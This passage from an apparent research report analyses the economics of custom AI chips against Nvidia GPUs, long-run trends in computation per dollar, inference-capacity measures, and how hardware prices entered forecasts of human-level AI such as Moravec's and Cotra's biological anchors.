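| $26,000 | 25,000 | 36,000 | 59,000 |
| $11,000 | 100,000 | 203,000 | 4.5 million |

A delay does the most damage when the saving is already small, because even a modest fall in GPU prices can then remove most of it. In the worst case in the table, the project will probably never pay for itself. The calculation also somewhat understates the cost of a delay, because it leaves out another year of salaries. If those came to $100 million, the break-even figure would rise from 203,000 to 244,000.

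OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is an example of this effect. OpenAI reports in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. But when OpenAI published these results in August 2026, Nvidia was already starting to ship its next generation, Rubin. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño and Rubin produce almost the same number of tokens per dollar. Most of Jalapeño's production is due at the end of 2027, when Nvidia may have a better GPU than Rubin.

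But Jalapeño is probably better than its tie with Rubin suggests. Nvidia's results used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, and OpenAI's did not. Shan and colleagues say this cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. However, OpenAI supplied all the Jalapeño figures, although the analysts watched the tests in its laboratory. The tests also used short, simple conversations, which are easier to optimise for than an AI agent's long sessions.

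### Who has reached the threshold

| Company | Chip | Latest volume |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | about 800,000 shipped by Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Amazon | Trainium | over 1 million deployed by December 2025 |
| Meta | MTIA | hundreds of thousands deployed by May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | in use since January 2026 |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño | a limited number in 2026, more in 2027 |

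Google's volume is far above any plausible break-even volume. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 rose 65% from the quarter before and were equal to 2 million H100s. At a saving of $5,000 per H100-equivalent, those shipments would save $10 billion, enough to recover a $500 million design cost in less than a week. This somewhat overstates Google's own gain, because some of the TPUs go to outside customers, who keep part of the saving, but those customers also increase the volume. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports demand from nearly 100 of them, and Broadcom has agreed to supply Anthropic with a further 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*.

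Amazon has passed the threshold too. It was running about 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic by October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), which is also the source of the volumes for Amazon and Meta. These chips are equivalent to roughly 330,000 H100s, or three times the higher threshold. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace as Alphabet Expects 2027 TPU Revenue* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Amazon put the annual pace of its custom-chip business at $25 billion, and that it plans to offer Trainium to customers beyond its own operations. The $25 billion may include other chips, since Amazon also designs CPUs.

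Meta is harder to judge because the hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips it uses for inference on Facebook and Instagram cover more than one design. It plans four more designs through 2027, roughly one every six months. If each design cost $500 million, the four would need to supply 400,000 H100-equivalents in total to break even at a saving of $5,000 each. Epoch AI says that Meta and Microsoft make far fewer custom chips than Google and Amazon, and Shan and colleagues say that neither company's programme has got off the ground. Both companies are still buying large numbers of Nvidia GPUs.

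OpenAI could reach the threshold with its first large deployment. Shan and colleagues give OpenAI's next goal as 100 megawatts of Jalapeño chips. A system of 128 chips needs about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts is enough for 80,000 chips. Each has 1.7 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, according to the specification in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), so the deployment would equal 137,000 H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the chips.

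Other model developers are at an earlier stage. According to *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders* (Liu, 2026), Anthropic confirmed on 5 August 2026 that it was building a team to design its own chips. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu have also begun chip projects.

### Custom chips' share of computing capacity

Custom chips probably provided between a fifth and a quarter of the world's new AI computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026. This is a rough calculation from Epoch AI's data. In the last quarter of 2025, Trainium2 and the TPU v6e together equalled about 580,000 H100s and made up 11% of new capacity, so the total was about 5.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, which implies 10.5 million three quarters later. Broadcom's 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs are 19%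 of that. Adding Trainium2's share of about 4% from the end of 2025 gives 23%.

The estimate depends on the quarter used. Because TPU shipments had doubled in a single quarter, the same method gives the TPU a share of only 12% in the second quarter. In a separate projection quoted by Tom's Hardware, 27.8% of the AI servers shipped in 2026 use custom chips. That projection counts servers rather than computing speed, so the two figures should not match exactly.

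### Why some programmes failed

Tesla spent years on Dojo, a system for training its self-driving software, and designed a 7nm chip with 50 billion transistors for it. It broke up the team in August 2025, after about 20 engineers had left to start their own company. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said he shut Dojo down "once it became clear that all paths converged to AI6", a chip that Tesla is developing for inference. This makes sense in break-even terms, because a company with two designs has to pay for both and can spread the cost of each over only part of its total chip volume. For now Tesla trains on Nvidia hardware.

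Microsoft's first AI chip, the Maia 100, never ran production AI services on a large scale. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft had designed it more for image processing than for generative AI. Its successor, the Maia 200, was about six months late. OpenAI, which was going to use the chip, had asked for design changes that made the simulations unstable, and the chip team lost staff.

Intel sells its specialised accelerator, Gaudi, to other companies, so it is not a custom chip in the sense used here. Intel had to win customers away from Nvidia. Immature software held back the third generation, and Intel cut its shipment target by more than 30% in 2024.

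The three projects failed for different reasons, and none failed because the chip couldn't do the arithmetic. These accounts are second-hand, and companies rarely explain in detail why a project failed.

### When models change before the chip is ready

Designing a chip and getting it into production usually takes two to three years. In Asia Times, the fund manager Nilesh Jasani argues that a custom chip becomes useless if developers switch to a different kind of model in the meantime. He expects custom chips to be used mainly for large, stable jobs such as ranking and recommendation, while the developers of the most advanced models keep renting GPUs.

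The Maia 100 supports this argument, but the TPU is a strong counterexample. Google trains its most advanced models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses them mainly for training. MBI Deep Dives' *The ASIC-GPU Standoff* quotes Google's engineers as saying that sceptics expected an ASIC to go out of date quickly, but that this "proved not to be the case". Later TPUs are larger and faster but keep the basic design of the TPU v2 from 2017. The design has lasted because it is specialised for matrix multiplication, which every major kind of model has used since then. Google's engineers added that the same is not true of all accelerators.

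The risk of a custom chip therefore depends on how much its designers assume about future models. OpenAI assumed fairly little when it designed Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues found that the chip runs other developers' models well, and they say some news reports were wrong to describe it as built for OpenAI's own models. Jalapeño's arrays can handle smaller matrices than a TPU's, so it should lose less speed on models with unusual dimensions.

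OpenAI also chose not to use disaggregated serving, in which separate chips process prompts and generate answers. This can be more efficient when the mix of work is fixed, but the mix changes during the day and between kinds of model, leaving one group of chips idle while the other has a queue. OpenAI gave up some efficiency to keep its chips useful when the work changes. Meta instead plans a new chip every six months, so each design has less time to go out of date, but Meta has to pay for more designs.

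### The cost of software

IBS estimates that a 2nm chip costs $725 million to design, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. Some of the software cost recurs because every new family of models needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation on one kind of chip. Some kernels for Jalapeño are about 3,000 lines long.

Nvidia's customers avoid most of this work, because most AI software is already written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company that switches to its own chip has to rewrite the parts of its software that depend on CUDA and then make them run fast on the new chip.

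Slow software also raises the break-even volume. Suppose the custom chip costs $6,000 per H100-equivalent and the GPU alternative $11,000, as before, but the custom chip's software achieves three-quarters of the GPU's utilisation. The owner then needs a third more chips for the same work. This raises the effective cost to $8,000 and cuts the saving to $3,000, so the break-even volume rises from 100,000 to 167,000. If the chip achieves less than 55% of the GPU's utilisation, it saves nothing.

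### Can AI make custom chips cheaper to develop?

Jalapeño is the best evidence so far that AI tools can reduce the cost of both design and software. OpenAI says the team went from initial design to tape-out in nine months with the help of its models. Once the chip was working, AI helped get three open models running at high speed within two months, although they were not in the original production plan. For selected parts of one of them, GPT-OSS, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing code by human experts.

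The evidence on software is more convincing because it compares AI with people on the same task. But it covers only some parts of one model, and OpenAI chose those parts. Shan and colleagues also report that throughput more than doubled at some settings in less than two weeks, with AI doing much of the programming.

The design time is harder to interpret because nobody knows how long Jalapeño would have taken without AI. Jasani argues that much of the speed came from Broadcom, which already had years of experience with such chips. The nine months also cover only part of the project. OpenAI began hiring the team about 16 months before tape-out, and roughly two more years will pass before it gets most of the chips. If AI had shortened the design phase by nine months, for example, the whole project would take about three and a half years instead of a little over four.

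AI made Jalapeño's matrix circuits about 10% smaller, but this hardly affects the price. If silicon is about a sixth of the manufacturing cost, as it is for Nvidia's B200, the saving is less than 2% of that cost.

OpenAI has not said what the project cost, and finishing a project faster does not necessarily make it cheaper. Frank Schirrmeister of the chip-technology company Arteris told Semiconductor Engineering that AI design tools shift spending from engineers to computing, because they make it easy to try many more versions of a circuit.

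Nvidia can use the same tools, and Jensen Huang told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that the company already uses "a ton of AI" to write kernels. Cheaper software could still hurt Nvidia more than it helps, since the difficulty of leaving CUDA is one reason customers accept Nvidia's prices. Shan and colleagues think this protection may already be gone. MBI Deep Dives expects it to weaken, but thinks Nvidia's position is safe in the near term because of its control over the supply chain.

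If AI does make switching easy, Nvidia may respond by cutting its prices, which would make custom chips less worthwhile. If a custom chip saves $5,000 per H100-equivalent, halving its $500 million design cost lowers the break-even volume from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 50,000. If Nvidia then cut the price of an H100-equivalent from $11,000 to $8,500, the saving would fall to $2,500 and the break-even volume would return to 100,000.

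## How fast has the price of computation fallen?

By most measurements, the computation a dollar buys has doubled every one and a half to two and a half years since the 1940s. A few analysts who looked at GPUs in the 2010s found doubling times of three to five years. Over a decade, a doubling time of 1.7 years gives about 59 times as much computation per dollar, and one of 4.4 years gives less than five times as much.

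### From the first computers to microprocessors

Several long-run estimates draw on data that the roboticist Hans Moravec collected for his book *Mind Children*. The economist William Nordhaus used much of it in 2001. To compare very different machines, he converted their speeds into "standard operations", a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications. He found that an inflation-adjusted dollar bought 55% more of these operations each year from 1940 onwards, a tenfold increase about every five years.

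The rate varied widely around that average. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which reviews these studies, Nordhaus found no improvement before 1940, growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and growth of around 80% a year from 1980.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the trend from a different dataset, compiled by John McCallum, for a study of what it would take to simulate a brain on a computer. They found that millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years. FLOP/s per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years, with an interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years. The second figure is more relevant to neural networks, whose computation is mostly arithmetic on non-integer numbers.

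Muehlhauser and Rieber extended the MIPS series to 2014 and found a tenfold improvement about every five years. Most of their data also came from Moravec, so their result gives little independent support to Nordhaus's.

### The slowdown in GPUs

In 2017, AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, checked whether the trend still held. Its researchers focused on GPUs, which gave more speed per dollar than CPUs, supercomputers or rented computing. Using launch prices and peak 32-bit speeds from Wikipedia, they estimated that price-performance was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with about every four years over the previous quarter of a century.

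Another estimate uses archived price lists from Passmark, which publishes benchmark results. It takes the 95th percentile of each list of the 50 best-value GPUs, because the very best entries were often errors, and gives a tenfold improvement in value every 12 years.

Grace (2017) described the data as "a real mess". Computing became more than ten trillion times cheaper over seventy years, so even numbers that are wrong by a large factor can show that trend, but they are useless for judging the last five years. Grace still thought the slowdown was probably real.

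Epoch AI's 2022 study, *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, found a faster rate. Across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, drawn from two existing datasets, peak 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). Epoch's researchers considered a doubling time below two years or above three implausible on this evidence. The figure became standard, and Our World in Data's *Scaling up* still quoted it in 2025.

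Epoch AI followed this in 2023 with a study of machine-learning hardware. According to ALLPCB's summary, computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years. When Epoch AI later announced its database of more than 100 GPUs and TPUs, it reported that leading AI chips had become 30% more cost-effective each year.

All these results can be converted to doubling times. The doubling time is the time for a tenfold increase multiplied by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. For a growth rate *g* per year, it is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), so 30% a year means a doubling in 2.6 years.

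| Study | Hardware and period | What a dollar buys | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 | Computers since 1940 | Standard operations per second | 1.6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Mostly CPUs | MIPS | 1.7 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Mostly CPUs | FLOP/s | 2.3 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014 | Computers, 1940–2014 | MIPS | 1.6 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best-value GPUs, about 2011–2017 | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | 3.0–4.8 |
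| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best-value GPUs, to early 2017 | Passmark score | 3.7 |
| Bergal, 2019 | GPUs | 32-bit FLOP/s | 4.4 |
| Bergal, 2019 | GPUs | 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.0 |
| Bergal, 2019 | GPUs | 16-bit fused multiply-adds | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Machine-learning chips | Speed per chip, not per dollar | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, hardware database | Leading AI chips | Performance | 2.6 |
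| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips bought in 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per second | 1.7 |

### Which chips, and at what price?

The choice of chips probably explains a good part of the gap between the 2017 AI Impacts trend and the much faster one Epoch AI found in 2022. When Epoch AI kept only the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, its doubling time rose from 2.46 years to 2.95, close to the lower end of the AI Impacts range. The unit can't explain the gap, because both studies used peak 32-bit GPU speeds.

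Epoch AI also looked at 26 GPUs that researchers had used for well-known machine-learning models, and found a doubling time of 2.07 years, with a wide interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Its researchers suspected that laboratories had started buying better GPUs as their budgets grew, in which case the faster rate would mostly reflect changes in what laboratories bought rather than improvements in the technology.

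A price series that follows one kind of processor also misses the gain from switching to another. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data seems to cover only CPUs, and price-performance in it appears to fall sharply in the last few years, by which time anyone who wanted cheap arithmetic would have bought a GPU. This omission is a serious problem for measuring what specialised chips have contributed.

In 2017, AI Impacts estimated that Google's TPU provided about 1 billion FLOP/s per dollar. AI Impacts left the chip out because outsiders could use TPUs only through cloud computing, which seemed an expensive way to buy computation. Google's own cost for a TPU was not public.

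Launch prices, which AI Impacts used where it could, don't reflect the price drops that often come later. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, the same chip's performance per dollar rose by 25% over that period.

### One chip, four trends

The choice of unit matters most for recent chips. Nvidia's K20X of 2012 performed about 4 trillion 32-bit operations a second and had no faster mode for shorter numbers. The table below compares it with the H100 of 2022. For illustration only, the last column uses an assumed H100 price of six times the K20X's, adjusted for inflation.

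| Operations counted | H100 speed (trillion per second) | Gain over the K20X | Doubling time, speed | Doubling time, speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 67 | 17× | 2.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 16-bit, Tensor Cores | 989 | 247× | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 8-bit, Tensor Cores | 1,979 | 495× | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Bit-operations | 15,800 | 124× | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |

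All four rows describe the same two chips. Under this assumption, the H100 is barely three times as cost-effective as the K20X in 32-bit arithmetic, but more than 80 times as cost-effective in 8-bit arithmetic.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that GPUs become 25 times as fast every five years, which is a doubling every 1.1 years. This claim is known as "Huang's law". Epoch AI found in 2022 that it strongly overstated the trend, as measured in 32-bit operations. The table gives almost exactly Huang's rate if one instead counts operations in the fastest format that each chip offers for neural networks. This method favours Nvidia, since an 8-bit operation does less than a 32-bit one.

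Series based on 32-bit speed miss most of the gain from specialised circuits because Nvidia designed those circuits for other number formats. The H100's Tensor Cores do 16-bit arithmetic almost 15 times as fast as its ordinary cores do 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's database announcement similarly separates growth in raw speed, about 20% a year, from further gains due to Tensor Cores and shorter number formats.

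In 2017, AI Impacts also collected 64-bit speeds and found that 64-bit speed per dollar had fallen markedly over five years. Its researchers dropped the 64-bit series because they guessed that manufacturers were sacrificing 64-bit speed for 32-bit speed. That was sensible, but the V100 with its Tensor Cores came out the same year, and after that 32-bit arithmetic was no longer manufacturers' main target either.

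Estimates differ on whether the price of computation fell faster at lower precision. Epoch AI had 16-bit speeds for 91 of its GPUs in 2022, and speed per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, which is statistically indistinguishable from its 32-bit result. Asya Bergal's 2019 estimates gave doubling times of 4.4 years for 32-bit operations and 1.8 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds, the operation that Tensor Cores perform. Epoch AI distrusted the 1.8-year figure because it rested on nine data points, which is too few for a precise rate. In hindsight, however, the gap between Bergal's figures was real, and it later grew.

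### Taking precision out of the unit

Epoch AI's precision-adjusted unit multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit width of the numbers it processes. The H100 performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so its adjusted speed is about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second at both precisions.

The H100's Tensor Cores are still 7.4 times as fast as its ordinary cores when speed is measured in bit-operations. The ordinary cores perform 67 × 32 ≈ 2,100 trillion bit-operations a second. The 15-fold gap between 32-bit and 16-bit speed is therefore the product of a factor of 2 from shorter numbers and a factor of 7.4 from specialised circuits.

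This makes the unit better for tracking hardware, since a manufacturer can't improve a chip's score just by shortening the numbers, but worse for measuring what a developer gets. If a model works as well with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, the developer can do twice as much with the same chip, and the unit doesn't count that gain.

The unit also removes the gain from lower precision only when halving the bit width exactly doubles the speed. The GB200 and GB300 both have about 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, yet the GB300 scores about a third higher per dollar. Its 4-bit speed is probably more than twice its 8-bit speed, and the excess raises its score.

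### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

All the GPU series so far treat a chip that sold in the millions and one that hardly anybody bought as equals. Epoch AI's newest series avoids this by adding up the bit-operations per second of the AI chips sold in each quarter and dividing by what buyers spent on them. It covers 24 chips and uses constant 2025 dollars. The quarterly averages below follow from Epoch AI's figures for each chip, with an H100 at its 2025 price counted as 1:

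| Quarter | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0.92 |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 0.89 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0.98 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.29 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.96 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.32 |

Epoch AI fits a growth rate of 49% a year to this series, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

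An exponential curve describes these three years poorly, however. Price-performance grew by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still getting H100s, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced them. The flat stretch at the start makes the fitted curve steeper than the overall change from the first quarter to the last, which was about 40% a year. Price-performance grew by only about 2% from the third to the fourth quarter of 2025, as one would expect once most buyers have switched. The next large step would have to come from a new generation of chips, and the series ends before Nvidia's Rubin went on sale.

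The average also depends on who is buying. In the second quarter of 2024, a tenth of the spending went on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia sold in China because of American export controls. It gave slightly more than a third of the H100's performance per dollar and lowered the average for the quarter by about 7%. Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPU v6e raised the average by about 7% at the end of 2025, although they made up only a twentieth of the spending.

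The doubling times of 1.7 years and the older 2.5 years measure different things, since the older one is for 32-bit speed and the average GPU on sale. Epoch AI's announcement of its database gives a long-run rate similar to the older one, a doubling every 2.6 years, for leading AI chips. But Epoch AI also calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective in bit-operations as Nvidia's P100 was at its launch in 2016, which over nine years is again a doubling every 1.7 years. That comparison starts from a chip without Tensor Cores, so it includes the whole gain from introducing them. A range of 1.7 to 2.6 years seems reasonable for AI chips over the past decade, and three years of data are too few to show that the trend has accelerated.

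### When arithmetic is not the limit

All of these series measure how fast a chip can calculate, but a chip that runs a trained model for only a few users spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. In an example from *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, 20 H100s serving a model with 1.6 trillion weights to one user reach about 0.2% of their maximum computing speed.

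Serving many users at once reduces the waiting, but the chip also has to store data about each conversation, and longer conversations take more memory. AI agents have very long conversations because they keep adding the files they read and the results of their actions. Memory size then limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a model's weights take up 60 gigabytes and each conversation another 2, and that the chip has to read all of it to produce one more token for every user. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the memory sizes and bandwidths:

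| | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 141 | 180 |
| Bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Conversations that fit | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Time to read everything (milliseconds) | 24 | 29 | 22.5 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 420 | 1,370 | 2,670 |
| Relative to the H100 | 1 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Peak 8-bit speed relative to the H100 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |

The H200 calculates no faster than the H100 but produces more than three times as many tokens. The model's weights fill three-quarters of the H100's memory, so the H200, with 76% more memory, has room for four times as many conversations at once.

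*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which scores each chip by how much of a fixed workload it could handle, taking into account memory and communication between chips as well as computing speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that on the index's modelled agent workloads, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high.

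Communication between chips accounts for part of this. Nvidia sells GPUs of the same generation in groups of 72, with fast links between them, and in groups of eight. The index gives each GPU in the larger group about 1.9 times the capacity of one in the smaller group. A large model has to be divided among several chips. Dividing it among 72 leaves each chip with fewer weights to store and more memory for conversations, but this works only if the chips can exchange results quickly.

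The factor of 25 comes from a model of how chips behave, but measurements make it believable. SemiAnalysis measured a GB300 rack at up to 65 times the H100's performance when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. Those are the largest gaps it found, and a typical gap would be smaller.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all the AI chips sold so far and reports that their capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Measured in 8-bit operations, the same chips' capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures are totals and mostly reflect how many chips companies bought. But both cover the same chips and the same spending, so dividing one by the other shows that capacity to run agents per unit of 8-bit speed rose by about 77% in a year. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

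Epoch AI's 2023 study found that memory had been improving more slowly than arithmetic, so the older price-performance series probably overstated progress for work limited by memory. For the same kind of work, they understate the recent improvement from the H100 to the GB300.

The new index also has weaknesses. Any single score depends on an assumed speed for each user, and that speed strongly affects how many tokens a system produces in total. Nexithon Technologies cites a test by the industry group MLCommons in which one of Nvidia's Rubin systems produced about 48,900 tokens a second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 32 for each. With five requests, the system produced only 804 tokens a second, but each request received about 161.

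Changes to the system around a chip can matter as much as the chip itself. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested a server with eight B300 GPUs on recorded sessions of coding agents. Adding shared storage for earlier parts of the sessions raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold, because without it 60% of the work on prompts repeated earlier calculations. WEKA has an obvious interest in this result, but it suggests that a dollar's worth of existing hardware can become several times more productive.

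The index also does not apply to training, which processes many examples at once and makes better use of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Speed per dollar is still the better guide to the cost of training a model.

### Prices that have gone up

Some of the prices behind these trends rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that H100 rental prices rose 40% during the year, so a dollar now rents 29% less time on the same chip. If rents for newer chips rose as much, and hardware kept improving by 49% a year, a developer who rents would end the year with only about 6% more computation per dollar.

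More expensive memory would also raise purchase prices. Nvidia's B200 contains 192 gigabytes of memory, which costs about $15 per gigabyte. If that price doubled, the chip's manufacturing cost would rise by about $3,600, from $6,400 to $10,000, including the memory lost in failed packages. Nvidia could absorb the increase and still make a large profit. But to keep a 75% gross margin on the extra cost, it would have to add $14,400 to a price of $30,000 to $40,000. That would cancel most of a year's improvement at the 49% rate.

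The pressure may continue, because demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts a shortage soon if these trends hold, particularly for agents with long contexts. The price of using the most capable models would then rise, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. They might not lose much, since Epoch AI also expects small models to match today's best models soon.

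## How did forecasts of human-level AI use hardware prices?

The oldest forecasts used only two numbers, the computing speed of the human brain and the rate at which computers get cheaper. Forecasters extended the price trend to find the year when a machine as fast as the brain would become affordable. Later models added the cost of training, better algorithms and growing budgets, so the price of hardware became one input among several.

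### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, because robot vision programs do a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

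Moravec thought that human-like machines would make economic sense once a computer fast enough to run them cost about $1,000. Computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War and every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every 12 months. At that pace, such a computer would fall to about $1,000 in the 2020s.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the method famous in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumed 10¹⁶ calculations a second for the brain, 100 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2020, and forecast human-level AI for 2029.

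Moravec considered specialised chips. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had only 1,000 MIPS of general-purpose power, but its chess chips let it evaluate moves as fast as a general-purpose machine of 3 million MIPS, a 3,000-fold gain on that one task. Moravec thought that a general-purpose machine might need ten or more times the resources of a specialised one, but he still measured everything in general-purpose MIPS. He noted that a specialised machine has to be replaced when the task changes, as it usually does in research.

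Moravec's price forecast has held up well. Grace (2015) put the price of a billion FLOP/s at about $3, while Moravec's graph implied about $1. His target was 100 million MIPS for $1,000, or roughly 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s by the conversion Grace used. $1,000 worth of H100 provides 3.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the price reached the target about when he said it would. But this depends on matrix circuits and shorter numbers. Without them, at 32 bits, the same $1,000 buys only 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about a seventeenth of the target.

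### Why fast hardware was not enough

In an earlier forecast, from 1988, Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. According to *Hans Moravec*, a collection of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, he got the growth in processing power almost exactly right. The AI didn't arrive, because a fast computer doesn't come with the algorithm or the training. A writer for the Foresight Institute asked whether researchers would find the "secret sauce" of AI only after the hardware to run it had become cheap and plentiful. In that case, the price of hardware would set the earliest possible date but be of little use for predicting the actual one.

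Moravec expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, to learn from large amounts of data, after which the manufacturer would copy the results into every robot. But he based his date for human-level AI on the price of the small computer that runs the finished program. He doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to developing a single artificial human when so many real humans were already available at low cost. That now looks like his biggest mistake about money, since a developer can spread the cost of one training run over millions of users.

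The $1,000 threshold is also questionable. In AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, a $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs 16 cents an hour, while its work could earn several hundred times as much. A buyer should therefore be willing to pay far more than $1,000, which would make the forecast date a bit over a decade earlier. Moravec instead moved his forecast later. By 2009 he expected the remaining gap to take another 20 to 30 years to close, apparently because he thought prices had been falling more slowly since 1990. AI Impacts knew of no evidence for such a slowdown.

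### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a much more detailed model in 2020. She asked when a developer could first afford to train a model whose effect on the world would rival the Industrial Revolution. That is possible once

$$\text{spending}\times\text{FLOP per dollar}\times\text{algorithmic gain}\;\ge\;\text{FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms}$$

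Cotra spent most of her effort on the hard part of the forecast, estimating how much computation it would take to train a human-level model. She based her estimates on the brain because it is the only working example of general intelligence, and she called the different ways of doing this "biological anchors".

Her starting point was an estimate of the brain's speed by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains step by step. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the central value. She assumed that an artificial network would need ten times as much, because its design would be less sophisticated. For networks of this size, she calculated the training compute as

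$$\text{training FLOP}=F\times H\times KP^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the 10¹⁶ FLOP that the network performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. *P* is the number of parameters (weights), around 3 × 10¹⁴. *KP*^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the network, where α is about 0.8. *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the network better or worse. Feedback on next-word prediction is almost immediate, but learning to run a company might take years of experience per example.

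A comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 revision, gives the median number of examples as 22 trillion. With a horizon of 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, the training compute is 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³³ FLOP. The model combines whole probability distributions, and its median for medium horizons is within a factor of five of this figure.

Cotra was least sure about the horizon, so she split it into three ranges. The table adds her three other anchors. The weights are Cotra's, and the medians come from Epoch AI's summary of her model:

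| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain performs by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
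| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems performed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Even more than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

She also ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train the game-playing system AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of values up to 10²⁷ FLOP. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have done it already and made a fortune.

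### Cotra's hardware prices

The left-hand side of the inequality needs a forecast for each of its three factors:

| Input | Cotra's 2020 value |
|---|---|
| Computation per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years |
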